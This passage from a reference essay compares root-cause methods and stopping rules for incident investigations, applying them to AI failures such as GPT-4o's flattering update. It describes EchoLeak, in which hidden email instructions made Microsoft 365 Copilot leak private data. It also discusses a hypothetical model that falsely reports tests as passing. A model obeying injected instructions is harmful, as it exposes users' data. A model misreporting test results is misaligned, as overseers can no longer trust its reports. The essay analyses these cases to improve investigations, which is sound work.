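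Leveson still ranks causes by depth to some extent. She sorts them into three levels: the events, the conditions that led directly to them, and systemic factors such as complacency and pressure to produce. She expects work on the systemic factors to improve safety most widely. Card's objection to automatically preferring the deepest cause applies here too.

### Asking "how" instead of "why"

John Allspaw, a software engineer who writes about the safety of computer systems, objects to asking "why?" at all. In *The Infinite Hows (or, the Dangers Of The Five Whys)* (2014), an article on his blog Kitchen Soap, he criticizes a common teaching example. A server failed because an engineer used an obscure subsystem incorrectly. The engineer didn't know how to use it because he or she had never been trained, and the manager did not believe in training new staff. The four answers move from a machine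 to a person's faults. Allspaw thinks that asking "why?" easily turns into asking "who?", and that people who expect blame will say less.

Allspaw would ask the engineer how the work was done, including how they became confident that the code would run properly and how they weighed the deadline against further testing. People answer such questions with a story, which includes things the investigator would not have known to ask about. The article recommends letting people tell the story before showing them any logs, repeating it back to them, picking out the moments when events could have gone differently, and finding out how things looked to them at each one. Allspaw takes useful prompts from the psychologist Gary Klein, such as asking "What were you expecting to happen?" or whether the situation resembled an earlier one.

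If an investigator asks the evaluators why they missed the false test reports, they will probably answer that nobody told them the training had changed. If the investigator asks how they choose their tests, they might explain that they copy the list from the previous release and add tests for anything new in the training team's notes. The investigator then learns that incomplete notes will always produce incomplete tests, and the evaluators don't have to defend themselves.

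The wording probably matters less than the attitude behind it. "Why did that seem safe?" also invites a story, while "How could you have missed that?" doesn't. Allspaw invites readers to try asking "how" instead of "why" but reports no trial comparing the two. The advice also conflicts with Toyota's. Masuda told investigators to examine things rather than ask people, which suits a pump, but a machine holds little evidence of why an engineer trusted some code.

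Stories do not end the regress, because a listener can always ask for more, but they suggest pausing once the investigator can see how a decision made sense to the person who made it. Kitchen Soap goes further and argues that investigators construct causes rather than find them, since they choose where to begin and when to stop. That may be true of root causes, but the choice of story does not affect whether the false reports stop when engineers restore the old reward signal.

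### Sorting the causes of AI agents' failures

An investigator can also ask a language model why it did something, but the answer may be inaccurate, as Anthropic acknowledged when it withdrew its claims about what Claude had believed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework that relies more on records. It divides the causes of an incident into three groups and lists the evidence investigators need for each. One of its examples is EchoLeak, a weakness researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. An attacker could send a message with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private information without the user doing anything.

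| Group | What it covers | Main evidence | In EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt, and the code around the model | Design documents, records of changes, logs from the surrounding code | The code around the model caught neither the malicious message nor the leak |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, and the information available | Users' prompts, material the agent read, records from the tools | The attacker's message was in an inbox that Copilot could read |
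| Cognitive errors | Mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | The model's written reasoning, its outputs and its actions | Copilot may have mistaken the hidden commands for the user's, or recognised them and obeyed |

The two possible cognitive errors call for different fixes. If Copilot could not tell whose instructions it was reading, Microsoft might mark outside text more clearly. If it could tell and followed them anyway, the model may need different training. Ezell and colleagues point out that outsiders can't determine which error occurred without the model's reasoning and the logs, which Microsoft has not published. Even the reasoning would have to be read with care, since what a model writes does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

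They therefore want developers to keep full records for a set period and to extend it when an incident needs investigating. They give the example of Anthropic, which in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. That is shorter than the seven weeks between the first of the three changes and Anthropic's post-mortem on Claude Code. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer keeps nothing, so incidents in their products may be impossible to reconstruct.

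Ezell and colleagues also use OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o as an example of a system factor, and note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. The framework fits the training side of that case well, but it has no obvious place for the release, because none of its three groups covers who approved a model or what could have stopped its release. This gap is surprising because the aviation method the framework draws on has a level for organisational influences. An analyst who used the framework to sort the false test reports would put the reward signal under system factors and the time limit under contextual factors, and might never record the missing release gate.

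Investigators also haven't agreed on basics such as how to define and count AI incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the rules and templates that governments and researchers have proposed for reporting them. Some definitions include near misses, while others require actual harm. Nobody has settled whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, so the two flattering versions of GPT-4o could be counted as one incident or two.

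Reporting forms also differ in how they treat causes. On the European Commission's template, reporters give a likely cause early on and the root cause in the final report, while the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, wants them to choose from detailed categories at the start. Sidhu and colleagues leave open how much detail about causes an early report should include. Detailed categories make reports easier to compare, but they may also lead reporters to choose a cause before anyone has investigated. The paper cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Many investigations will therefore begin with little more than a user's complaint.

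### AI analysts that check one another

Some researchers have begun to use AI for the analysis itself. Sidhu and colleagues mention a project by Simon Mylius in which language models suggest causes for fault trees from incident reports. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger system, built to investigate software failures in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. The system starts with a person's short report and a recording from the truck. Several AI analysts then work separately on the same summary of the evidence. One draws fault trees, another uses the 5 Whys, Ishikawa diagrams and a method of comparing where a problem did and did not occur, and a third traces the code. A fourth looks for recent changes that might have introduced the fault. If the person who reported the failure suggested a cause, only a fifth analyst sees the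 suggestion, so that it can't mislead the others. The system ranks an explanation higher when several analysts reach it.

The researchers tested the system on 12 past incidents that Volvo had already fixed. In 10 of them, the system's top three explanations included a file that the fix had changed, compared with 8 for a single AI agent with the same model and tools. The researchers say this gap could be due to chance because there were so few cases. The system typically cost US$8.69 per incident, against US$0.94 for the single agent. Two Volvo engineers who knew the fixes then judged the system's explanations. One accepted at least one of the top three in 9 cases, and the other in only 4. Investigators will find it even harder to agree on an explanation when nobody knows the answer.

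Ranking explanations by agreement can mislead. In one incident, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp, and in some repeat runs drove onto the edge. The truck had briefly gone too fast, which switched off the software that looks for ground a truck can't drive on. Only one of the separate analysts worked this out, so the system ranked the correct explanation third. The person who reported the incident blamed the speed control, and the single agent followed that theory in all three of its explanations. In another case, though, only the analyst that had seen the reporter's theory found an explanation that both engineers gave full marks.

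Agreement among these analysts is weaker evidence than agreement among independent investigators. They all use one model, Claude Sonnet 5, and begin with the same summary, so they may all miss the same things. Suppose an explanation has a 10% chance of being right, and an analyst would propose it 60% of the time if it were right and 20% if it were wrong. One analyst's support raises the chance to 25%. Support from three independent analysts would raise it to 75%. If the three always gave the same answer, the chance would stay at 25%. For Volvo's analysts, the figure is presumably in between, since they use different methods.

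Seegers and colleagues found that at least two analysts had contributed to eight of the nine explanations that an engineer accepted. This result seems encouraging, though it would be more informative if compared with the same figure for the explanations that both engineers rejected. A stronger test would use models from different companies and give each one the raw recording.

The system also has an easier task than most investigators of AI failures. It can stop at a faulty piece of code because the researchers judge its answers against the code that Volvo changed. It does not have to explain why an engineer wrote the code that way or why Volvo's tests missed the fault. Answering those questions would require information about the people involved, which a recording from a truck does not contain.

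### What the richer methods cost

Drawing a control structure and interviewing everyone in it requires training and takes far longer than asking five questions in a meeting. Leveson complains that in published comparisons the teams using STPA, a related method that looks for hazards before an accident, were often new to it and did it badly. AI analysts may reduce the effort for faults in code. But extra time alone doesn't guarantee a wider view. Wong (2021), in *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System*, found that even in-depth investigations in health care often concentrate on mistakes by frontline staff.

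A thorough method also produces more findings than anyone can act on, as Card's causal tree did for a single medication error. A CAST analysis can yield recommendations for every controller. Neither method provides a way to decide which to carry out first. A company with forty recommendations may choose the cheapest five. That selection could be as narrow as a single chain of whys, and its narrowness could be harder for outsiders to notice.

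There is little evidence on whether these methods prevent enough failures to justify their drawbacks. Leveson writes that very few scientific comparisons exist, and singles out a 2022 trial at a fertiliser plant as the best. Expert teams analysed the same equipment with STPA and with HAZOP, an older method in which a team looks for departures from normal operation, such as a pipe with no flow. Neither team knew that a hydrogen fire had occurred there. The HAZOP team proposed 436 actions but missed a requirement for a gas valve that had contributed to the fire. Leveson, who developed STPA, presents the result as favouring it. The trial covered only one plant, and it tested how well people foresee hazards rather than how well they explain an accident afterwards. The experiment on the Uber crash did concern an accident, but it measured how much analysts agreed, not whether their recommendations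 would have worked.

A direct trial would assign incidents at random to the 5 Whys or to CAST and count how many recurred. If 20% recurred after the 5 Whys and 10% after CAST, researchers would need about 200 incidents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few AI companies publish that many post-mortems, so several would have to pool theirs. They would first have to agree on what counts as a recurrence.

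## Where to stop when no cause dominates

Companies can't wait for a trial like that before deciding when to end an investigation. *Root cause analysis (RCA)* (2015), a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), advises investigators to write a stopping rule into the scope of the inquiry where possible, or to settle it at review points. The standard defines a root cause as one with no predecessor "relevant for the purpose of the analysis", and notes that an event normally has more than one root cause. Investigators choose the rule themselves. The standard's example is to stop at the last point where someone can identify a corrective action, before reaching causes such as the weather.

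Several organisations have published rules for when to stop asking why, most of them designed for a single chain of causes. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users is a hard case for them, because the questions about it formed three chains (training, evaluation and release) and no single cause explained all three.

### Stopping after five answers

Hardly anyone who teaches the 5 Whys takes the number literally. In *How Many Whys Should I Ask?* (2011), Richardson draws on ten years at Toyota's Kentucky plant and mentions cases that needed two questions and others that needed nine. The University of Arizona's *5 Whys: Root Cause Analysis Guide* (2026), written for clinical trial staff, gives a usual range of three to seven and warns against stopping arbitrarily at five. Reliamag's *5 Whys Root Cause Analysis*, written for maintenance engineers, recommends four. It attributes that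 number to an analysis of investigations in several industries but cites no data.

In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI has published answers to only about three successive questions on training and four each on evaluation and release. If five had been required, an investigator would have had to guess why the company reviewed the model's behaviour less formally than other risks. The rule would then have required fixing whatever cause the investigator had guessed.

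The Arizona guide uses a test instead of a fixed number of whys. After each answer, the team asks whether the problem would probably recur if they corrected that factor, and they keep asking why if it would. Otherwise, they may have found the root cause, and they stop once the group agrees. NASA's *Root Cause Analysis Overview* (2003) has investigators ask a similar question about every entry on a causal tree and remove any entry if correcting it would not have prevented the failure.

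Both are versions of the but-for test, so both go wrong when causes act together. OpenAI suspected three training changes of producing the flattery. Suppose any two of them were enough. A team using the Arizona test would reject all three and keep asking why. A team using NASA's test would remove all three from its tree, or at best keep them as contributing factors. If the flattery needed all three changes, the first one the Arizona team examined would pass the test, and the team could stop without discussing the others.

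The Arizona guide partly avoids this problem by letting the questions branch. In its example, three trial participants missed their week 8 visit. One branch ends with a missing reminder procedure, and the other with a tracking log that nobody was assigned to update. The team repairs both causes. For GPT-4o, the same approach would have led to a plan that included both a change to the rewards and a new test. However, the guide offers no way to tell whether the team has found all the branches, and a group can agree too early that it has.

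### Stopping at a broken process

*In defense of 5 whys*, by the software company Atlassian, tells teams to continue until they reach a broken process, and never to stop at a person or a technical glitch. Richardson similarly traces root causes to a standard that was missing, wrong or not followed. NASA's investigators continue until they reach organisational factors such as budgets, training and policy, unless the data run out or they reach a problem that neither NASA nor its contractor can correct. In NASA's example, a fuse blows and the lights go out. Someone can replace the fuse and repair the short circuit, but other systems may fail in the same way if the budget is too small to maintain the wiring.

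This rule would have worked fairly well for OpenAI. It leads to a sycophancy test in the release process and a policy that lets bad behaviour block a launch, both of which OpenAI promised. But it would have missed the training rewards as a cause, because OpenAI had followed its usual process of testing changes separately and then merging them. An investigator could call that process broken because nobody tested the merged model for sycophancy, but this only leads back to the evaluation chain.

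A broken process is also too easy to find, because any failure can count as the lack of a process to prevent it. Richardson's categories are more specific, but they can still support different conclusions about the same failure. OpenAI's written standard for its models discouraged sycophancy, so one investigator could conclude that the training team had not followed a standard and suggest changing the rewards. Another could conclude that the evaluators had no standard requiring a test and suggest adding a test.

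Ohno's own example breaks Atlassian's rule by stopping at a missing strainer. The strainer is a part, not a process, so a team following the rule would have to keep asking why.

### Stopping at the limit of control

NRC Health's *5-Whys Worksheet* advises teams to go back to the previous answer if they can't control the final one. Reliamag requires a cause within the organisation's control or influence, evidence for every link, a specific and affordable repair, and a way to measure whether the repair worked. It adds that causes beyond the organisation's boundary might be correct but "operationally useless".

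Richardson illustrates the rule with someone who is late for work. The person overslept because the alarm clock didn't go off, and the clock failed because the power had gone out overnight. Asking why again and again leads through lightning and the jet stream to the rotation of the Earth. Richardson stops at the power cut and recommends a battery backup. But the person can't control the power cut either, so under the worksheet's rule they would go back to the clock, because they can control whether a power cut silences the alarm.

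It is therefore better to ask whether someone can block a cause's effect than whether they can remove the cause. OpenAI could not stop users from enjoying flattery, for example, but it could give their ratings less weight in training.

The control rule is sensible in a single factory, where the manager who asks the questions can also order most of the repairs. OpenAI as a whole was in much the same position with GPT-4o. However, Reliamag applies its boundary check to what the maintenance or operations team can influence. If each of OpenAI's teams had stopped at what it could influence itself, the training team would have stopped at the rewards, the evaluators at their list of tests, and the managers at their decision to launch. Each would have found a useful repair, but none would have had reason to examine questions that involved several teams, such as how much a tester's doubts should count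 against a good result with users.

The rule fails more seriously when repairs work only in combination. In the earlier invented case, the release gate lacked a test and the manager would have ignored the test's result, so neither repair would have helped without the other. The evaluators and the manager would each find nothing within their own control that could have prevented the failure, and would leave the problem to the training team. Someone with authority over both could see that the two repairs would work together, but there may be no such person if the evaluators and the manager work for different companies.

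Within one company, an investigator with enough authority can solve this problem. Eric Ries, a founder of the software company IMVU, advises in *How to conduct a Five Whys root cause analysis* (Startup Lessons Learned, 2009) that whoever runs the meeting should have an executive's backing to assign tasks across the organisation, because the questions often cross departments. The IEC standard also suggests adding people to the team so that an organisational boundary doesn't halt the investigation.

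### Acting in proportion at every level

Ries also has a way to avoid choosing between causes. Ries (2008) recommends a correction for every answer in the chain, and gives the example of a website that went down:

| Answer to "why?" | Correction |
|---|---|
| The servers were working at full capacity | Bring the site back up |
| New code contained an infinite loop | Remove the code |
| An engineer made a mistake | Help the engineer understand why the code fails |
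| The engineer had not written a test for it | Train the engineer to write tests |
| The engineer was new and had not learned to do so | Add such training to the orientation for new engineers |

The total time spent on corrections after a failure should be proportional to the loss it caused. If five people each lost a day to the outage, Ries would spend about five working days on the corrections. If three customers lost 25 cents each, a few hours might be enough. The time spent should always have a minimum and a maximum.

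A large repair can therefore begin with a small step. If the ideal training programme would take six weeks to set up and the failure was minor, a manager might spend one hour on it, and another hour the next time an untrained engineer causes trouble. IMVU started with a web page listing problems that new engineers had recently run into. The page grew into a curriculum with mentors, and most new engineers eventually released code on their first day. A reader objected that a 20-hour job could take 40 or 60 hours if people kept stopping and restarting it. Ries accepted that working in small steps can take longer, but thought the lower risk of spending time on an unimportant problem made up for it.

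A reviewer at Gemba Academy, which teaches Toyota's methods, objects that the extra corrections merely add cost. The reviewer argues that repairing the true root cause prevents everything above it in the chain, and that if it doesn't, the chain was wrong. This assumes that repairs always work. If a repair to the deepest cause works 80% of the time, the failure has a 20% chance of recurring. Three repairs at different levels that each work only half the time would reduce that chance to 12.5%, as long as they fail independently. The objection also assumes a single chain, so it is weak when several causes act together.

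For GPT-4o, the result would have depended on how a team reconciled two pieces of Ries's advice. He wants teams to ask why each problem happened and why their process didn't prevent it, which would have started the training chain and the evaluation chain. But he also tells them to stay on one line of inquiry, because people can derail a meeting by insisting on more and more side causes. A team that followed only the evaluation chain would have made corrections at four levels without changing the rewards. It would have withdrawn the update, written a sycophancy test, brought the related research into the release process and made the review of behaviour more formal.

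Ries accepts this risk because he expects serious problems to return and to be given a larger budget each time. That works for faults that are frequent and do little harm. The March version of GPT-4o was reportedly sycophantic too, so OpenAI could have started work on a sycophancy test before April if it had treated that version as a failure. But if a user stops taking medication because a chatbot approved, the company shouldn't wait for a second case before giving the problem a larger budget.

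The cost of a past failure can also be a poor guide to the cost of the next one. The IEC standard notes that events with minor effects may share root causes with an event that has a large effect. If an engineer happens to notice that a model is about to delete a customer's records, the failure has cost almost nothing, and Ries's formula would allow only the minimum budget. *Root Cause Methods*, a text on a nuclear training website, matches the effort of an investigation to the significance of the event, which leaves more room for judgement. Duphily's (2014) summary of advice from the American space industry, *Root Cause Investigation (RCI) Best Practices Guide Product Overview*, uses both the severity of a failure and the risk that it will recur.

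### Asking only when the answer is worth its cost

A team can also compare the cost of another question with what the answer might save. Researchers who design software for diagnosing faults have worked out how to do this. *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (2013) starts from the premise that the main aim is to repair the device or cure the patient, not just to find out what is wrong. The software chooses the next step by estimating the expected cost of different plans. *Integrating Learning from Examples into the Search for Diagnostic Policies* (2011) describes the method that Heckerman and colleagues used. At each step, they compared the expected cost of starting repairs immediately with that of making one observation first and then starting repairs. If observing first had the lower expected cost, they made the observation and repeated the comparison.

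For the 5 Whys, this becomes a *value rule*, which is to ask again only if the expected gain from a better choice of repair exceeds the cost of asking. In symbols, ask if

p × (L − R) > C

where p is the chance that the inquiry reveals a worthwhile repair, L is the further loss that this repair would prevent, R is the cost of the repair, and C is the cost of the inquiry.

Here is an example with invented numbers, in thousands of pounds. A failure costs 1,000. The company has added a new test, which leaves an 8% chance of a repeat over the next year, so the expected loss is 80. A further inquiry would cost 15 and has a 40% chance of revealing a process repair. That repair would cost 20 and cut the risk to 3%, for an expected loss of 30. It would therefore prevent 50 of loss for 20, and the expected gain from looking for it is

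0.4 × (50 − 20) = 12

This is less than 15, so the company should stop.

Now suppose the same repair would also prevent 50 of expected loss from other failures. If it required the training team to report every change to the rewards, for instance, evaluators could use the reports to catch many faults besides the one under investigation. The expected gain becomes

0.4 × (100 − 20) = 32

This is more than 15, so the company should continue. NASA's investigators have the same reason to ask about the maintenance budget after someone has replaced the fuse.

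The result depends on whose losses the investigators count. If the other failures would happen to another team, an investigator who counts only their own team's losses values the inquiry at 12 and stops, although it is worth 32 to the company. The problem is worse between two companies, because neither has much reason to pay for an answer that mainly benefits the other. A company can also underestimate the losses from the original failure by leaving out harm to its users, much of which never appears in its accounts.

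An answer that would not change anyone's decision has no value under this rule. If OpenAI would have removed the thumbs-up reward anyway, it did not need to measure exactly how much that reward contributed to the flattery. The measurement would be worth making if the company wanted to keep the reward and correct something else.

A team can stop too early if it looks only one question ahead. Suppose an inquiry costs 15 and can't reveal a repair by itself, but must come before a second inquiry that also costs 15 and has an 80% chance of revealing a repair worth 80 after the repair's own cost. Under the value rule, the team would reject the first inquiry because its immediate gain is zero, even though the two together have an expected gain of 64 for a cost of 30. "Why?" questions are often like this. A team that learns "nobody told the evaluators" can find a much better repair by asking why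 nobody told them. An investigator can allow for this by estimating the value of two or three questions together.

Joint causes make the calculation harder. Heckerman and colleagues found an efficient way to compute the best plan when only one component is broken and the only possible actions are repairs. When causes interact, each repair changes how much the others would help, so the team has to re-estimate their benefits each time.

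### A combined rule

The rule below combines the useful parts of the others. It is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has tested it.

End a branch of questions when all of these are true:

- Evidence supports the last cause in the branch.
- Someone has the authority to change that cause or block its effect.
- A further answer would not alter the choice of repairs.

The whole inquiry should end when the repairs together block every known path to the failure, or when a named person accepts the remaining risk. If a branch reaches the boundary of a team or company, the investigators should pass the next question to a named owner on the other side instead of stopping.

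A branch can end at a probable cause if the post-mortem labels it "probable", a term NASA lets investigators use when there is more evidence for a cause than against it. The person with authority doesn't have to be on the investigating team. When investigators aren't sure whether to look for another answer, they can use the value rule. If they decide the answer isn't worth getting, they should list the unanswered question among the remaining risks. In the invented example, someone would have to sign to accept an 8% chance of losing 1,000.

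If the team has drawn a fault tree, the known paths are its minimal cut sets. In the earlier tree for false test reports, the team could stop following the missing-test branch once someone had agreed to add the test. The whole inquiry had to continue, though, because a manager could still ignore the result.

The published evidence on GPT-4o would not satisfy the rule:

| Branch and last well-described cause | Evidence | Who could change it | How a further answer could alter the repairs |
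|---|---|---|---|
| Training: combined changes weakened the main reward | Weak, because OpenAI published no ablation | The training team | It could show which changes to undo |
| Evaluation: no test for sycophancy | Strong, from OpenAI's description of its own tests | The evaluators and whoever sets the release process | It could show why existing research had not become a test |
| Release: testers' doubts could not block the launch | Mixed, because OpenAI and its employees differ on how clearly staff had seen the problem | The executives in charge of releases | It could show whether staff needed a better test or more power |

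All three branches therefore remain open, though OpenAI may have answered these questions privately. Its promised repairs block more paths than a sycophancy test alone would. For example, OpenAI planned to let some users volunteer to try new versions early, which could reveal problems nobody had thought to test for. The company also admitted that its evaluations "won't catch everything". Under the combined rule, a named person would have to accept that remaining risk, but OpenAI did not name anyone in its post.

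A question passed to another organisation needs a named person to answer it, not just a note saying "referred to supplier". Suppose a company finds that its licensed model makes false test reports. It could ask a particular person at the training firm whether any reward favoured answers that sounded finished, and agree on a date for the reply. Meanwhile, it can lengthen the time limit and have its software check that tests have run before showing users a claim that they passed. If no answer arrives, the question stays open, and someone at the company must either accept the risk or stop using the model. An outside investigator whose agreed scope excludes training can likewise name the question and the person who should answer it.

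A company can also turn a cause it doesn't control into a question about its own choices. When a reader asked what to do if a client had caused the problem, Ries suggested asking how to serve the client with less waste, or whether to serve them at all. IMVU faced this choice with customers who used Windows 98, an old and unreliable system. It compared the revenue from these customers with the trouble that its 5 Whys meetings had traced to Windows 98, and decided to keep supporting them.

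### Guesses, gaming and unknown paths

The value rule needs numbers that investigators usually have to guess. In the invented example, the company should stop if the failure costs 1,000 but continue if it costs more than 1,150. It should also continue if the chance of finding the repair is above 50%, rather than the 40% originally guessed. Few investigators could justify either estimate that precisely.

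The team can start from the break-even point and ask whether the chance of finding a better repair is more or less than half, which is easier than estimating the chance itself. If people can't agree even on that, the calculation hasn't settled the matter, and the team can reasonably decide based on the severity of the failure. A team that doesn't use numbers makes the same guesses, but other people can't see or dispute them.

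Teams can also manipulate the rule. Evaluators can underestimate the next question's chance of success to end an inquiry, or overestimate it to shift attention to the training team. Managers under pressure to release a model may accept every remaining risk. Duphily lists cost and schedule constraints, a rush to judgement and a lack of commitment from management among the reasons investigations miss the true root cause, and all of these make a low estimate attractive.

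A company can reduce this temptation by fixing the stopping rule before it knows where the questions will lead, as the IEC standard recommends, and by having someone outside the affected teams make the estimates. The standard also excludes people who may have helped cause the failure from the investigating team, although investigators still collect evidence from them. Atlassian, by contrast, wants everyone involved in the incident to take part in the post-mortem. The two approaches are compatible if the people involved help find the causes but don't decide when to stop looking. The person who accepts the remaining risk should also have the power to delay the release, because without it they can't effectively refuse the risk.

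The company can then compare the estimates with what happens. Suppose ten repairs should each leave a 3% chance of a repeat, and three of the ten failures recur. If the estimates were right and the failures were independent, this would happen only about 0.3% of the time, so the estimates were too optimistic. The check works best for failures that are common or easy to reproduce, because a company that has one serious failure a year would need a decade to collect ten.

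Unknown paths are a more serious difficulty, because a team can block every path it knows and still have the same failure again. Duphily gives an example, which the guide calls notional. In February 2009, a payload fairing, the shell that protects a satellite during launch, failed to separate. Investigators identified four possible root causes, and engineers acted on them. In March 2011, a fairing again failed to separate, and investigators found two likely intermediate causes but no root cause. The combined rule might have allowed the first inquiry to close, but it would at least have required someone to state that the four causes were only possible and to accept the risk of launching again.

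Investigators can't find a causal path that nobody has imagined, whatever stopping rule they use, but they can write down what would make them reopen the inquiry, such as a repeat of the failure or a complaint that none of the known paths explains. OpenAI could do this with GPT-4o because it could release a version, watch for complaints and restore the old one within about a day. A satellite operator can't call back a rocket, so it has a reason to ask more questions before the launch.

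Finally, a rule that involves several teams can leave nobody in charge. In the Arizona guide's clinical trial, the tracking log went out of date because nobody had the job of updating it, and the same can happen to a list of repairs. Each repair and each question passed to another team therefore needs one named person responsible for it, even if many people do the work. Another person should be responsible for the whole inquiry, because otherwise every team can finish its own repair while a causal path between teams remains unfixed. An executive can appoint this person within a company. If several companies are involved, a contract may have to provide for the appointment before anything goes wrong.

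### Choosing repairs and assigning blame

Naming the person who will make a repair is different from naming the person at fault. *Root Cause Methods* calls for an investigation to assign responsibility for corrective actions. This is compatible with the IEC standard, which excludes responsibility and liability for the event itself. IEC's public summary repeats that the techniques are not designed to assign them. If the training team concealed a change to the rewards, the easiest repair may still be a new test, which the evaluators would have to write although they did nothing wrong.

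Mixing the two purposes makes the repairs worse. A team that expects punishment for every cause it admits has a reason to stop asking early, or to find a cause in another team. Ries watches for vague phrases such as "a mistake was made" in meetings, because they suggest that people fear retribution. He thinks it may take months to build enough trust for people to speak openly. When a reader worried that staff would associate the 5 Whys with colleagues losing their jobs, he replied that companies must avoid punitive measures altogether.

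That promise would be hard to keep if someone had lied about a test result or knowingly released a dangerous model. Companies, regulators and courts need some way to deal with such conduct, but inquiries into it need a different stopping rule. An inquiry into what to repair can end when every known path to the failure is blocked, even if nobody has established who knew about the reward change. Assigning blame requires establishing what each person knew and what their job required, and it may mean pursuing a cause that no longer needs repair. Liability also depends on legal rules about deliberate acts and shared causes, which have little to do with which safeguard is cheapest.

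The two inquiries still need some of the same facts. The people choosing repairs need to know if the training team deliberately hid a change, because a repair that relies on the team to keep honest notes would then probably fail. The people deciding on blame will want the post-mortem, since it may contain the best record of what happened. A company can't guarantee that a court will never see its post-mortem, but it can have different people run the two inquiries and tell staff in advance how it will use their statements.
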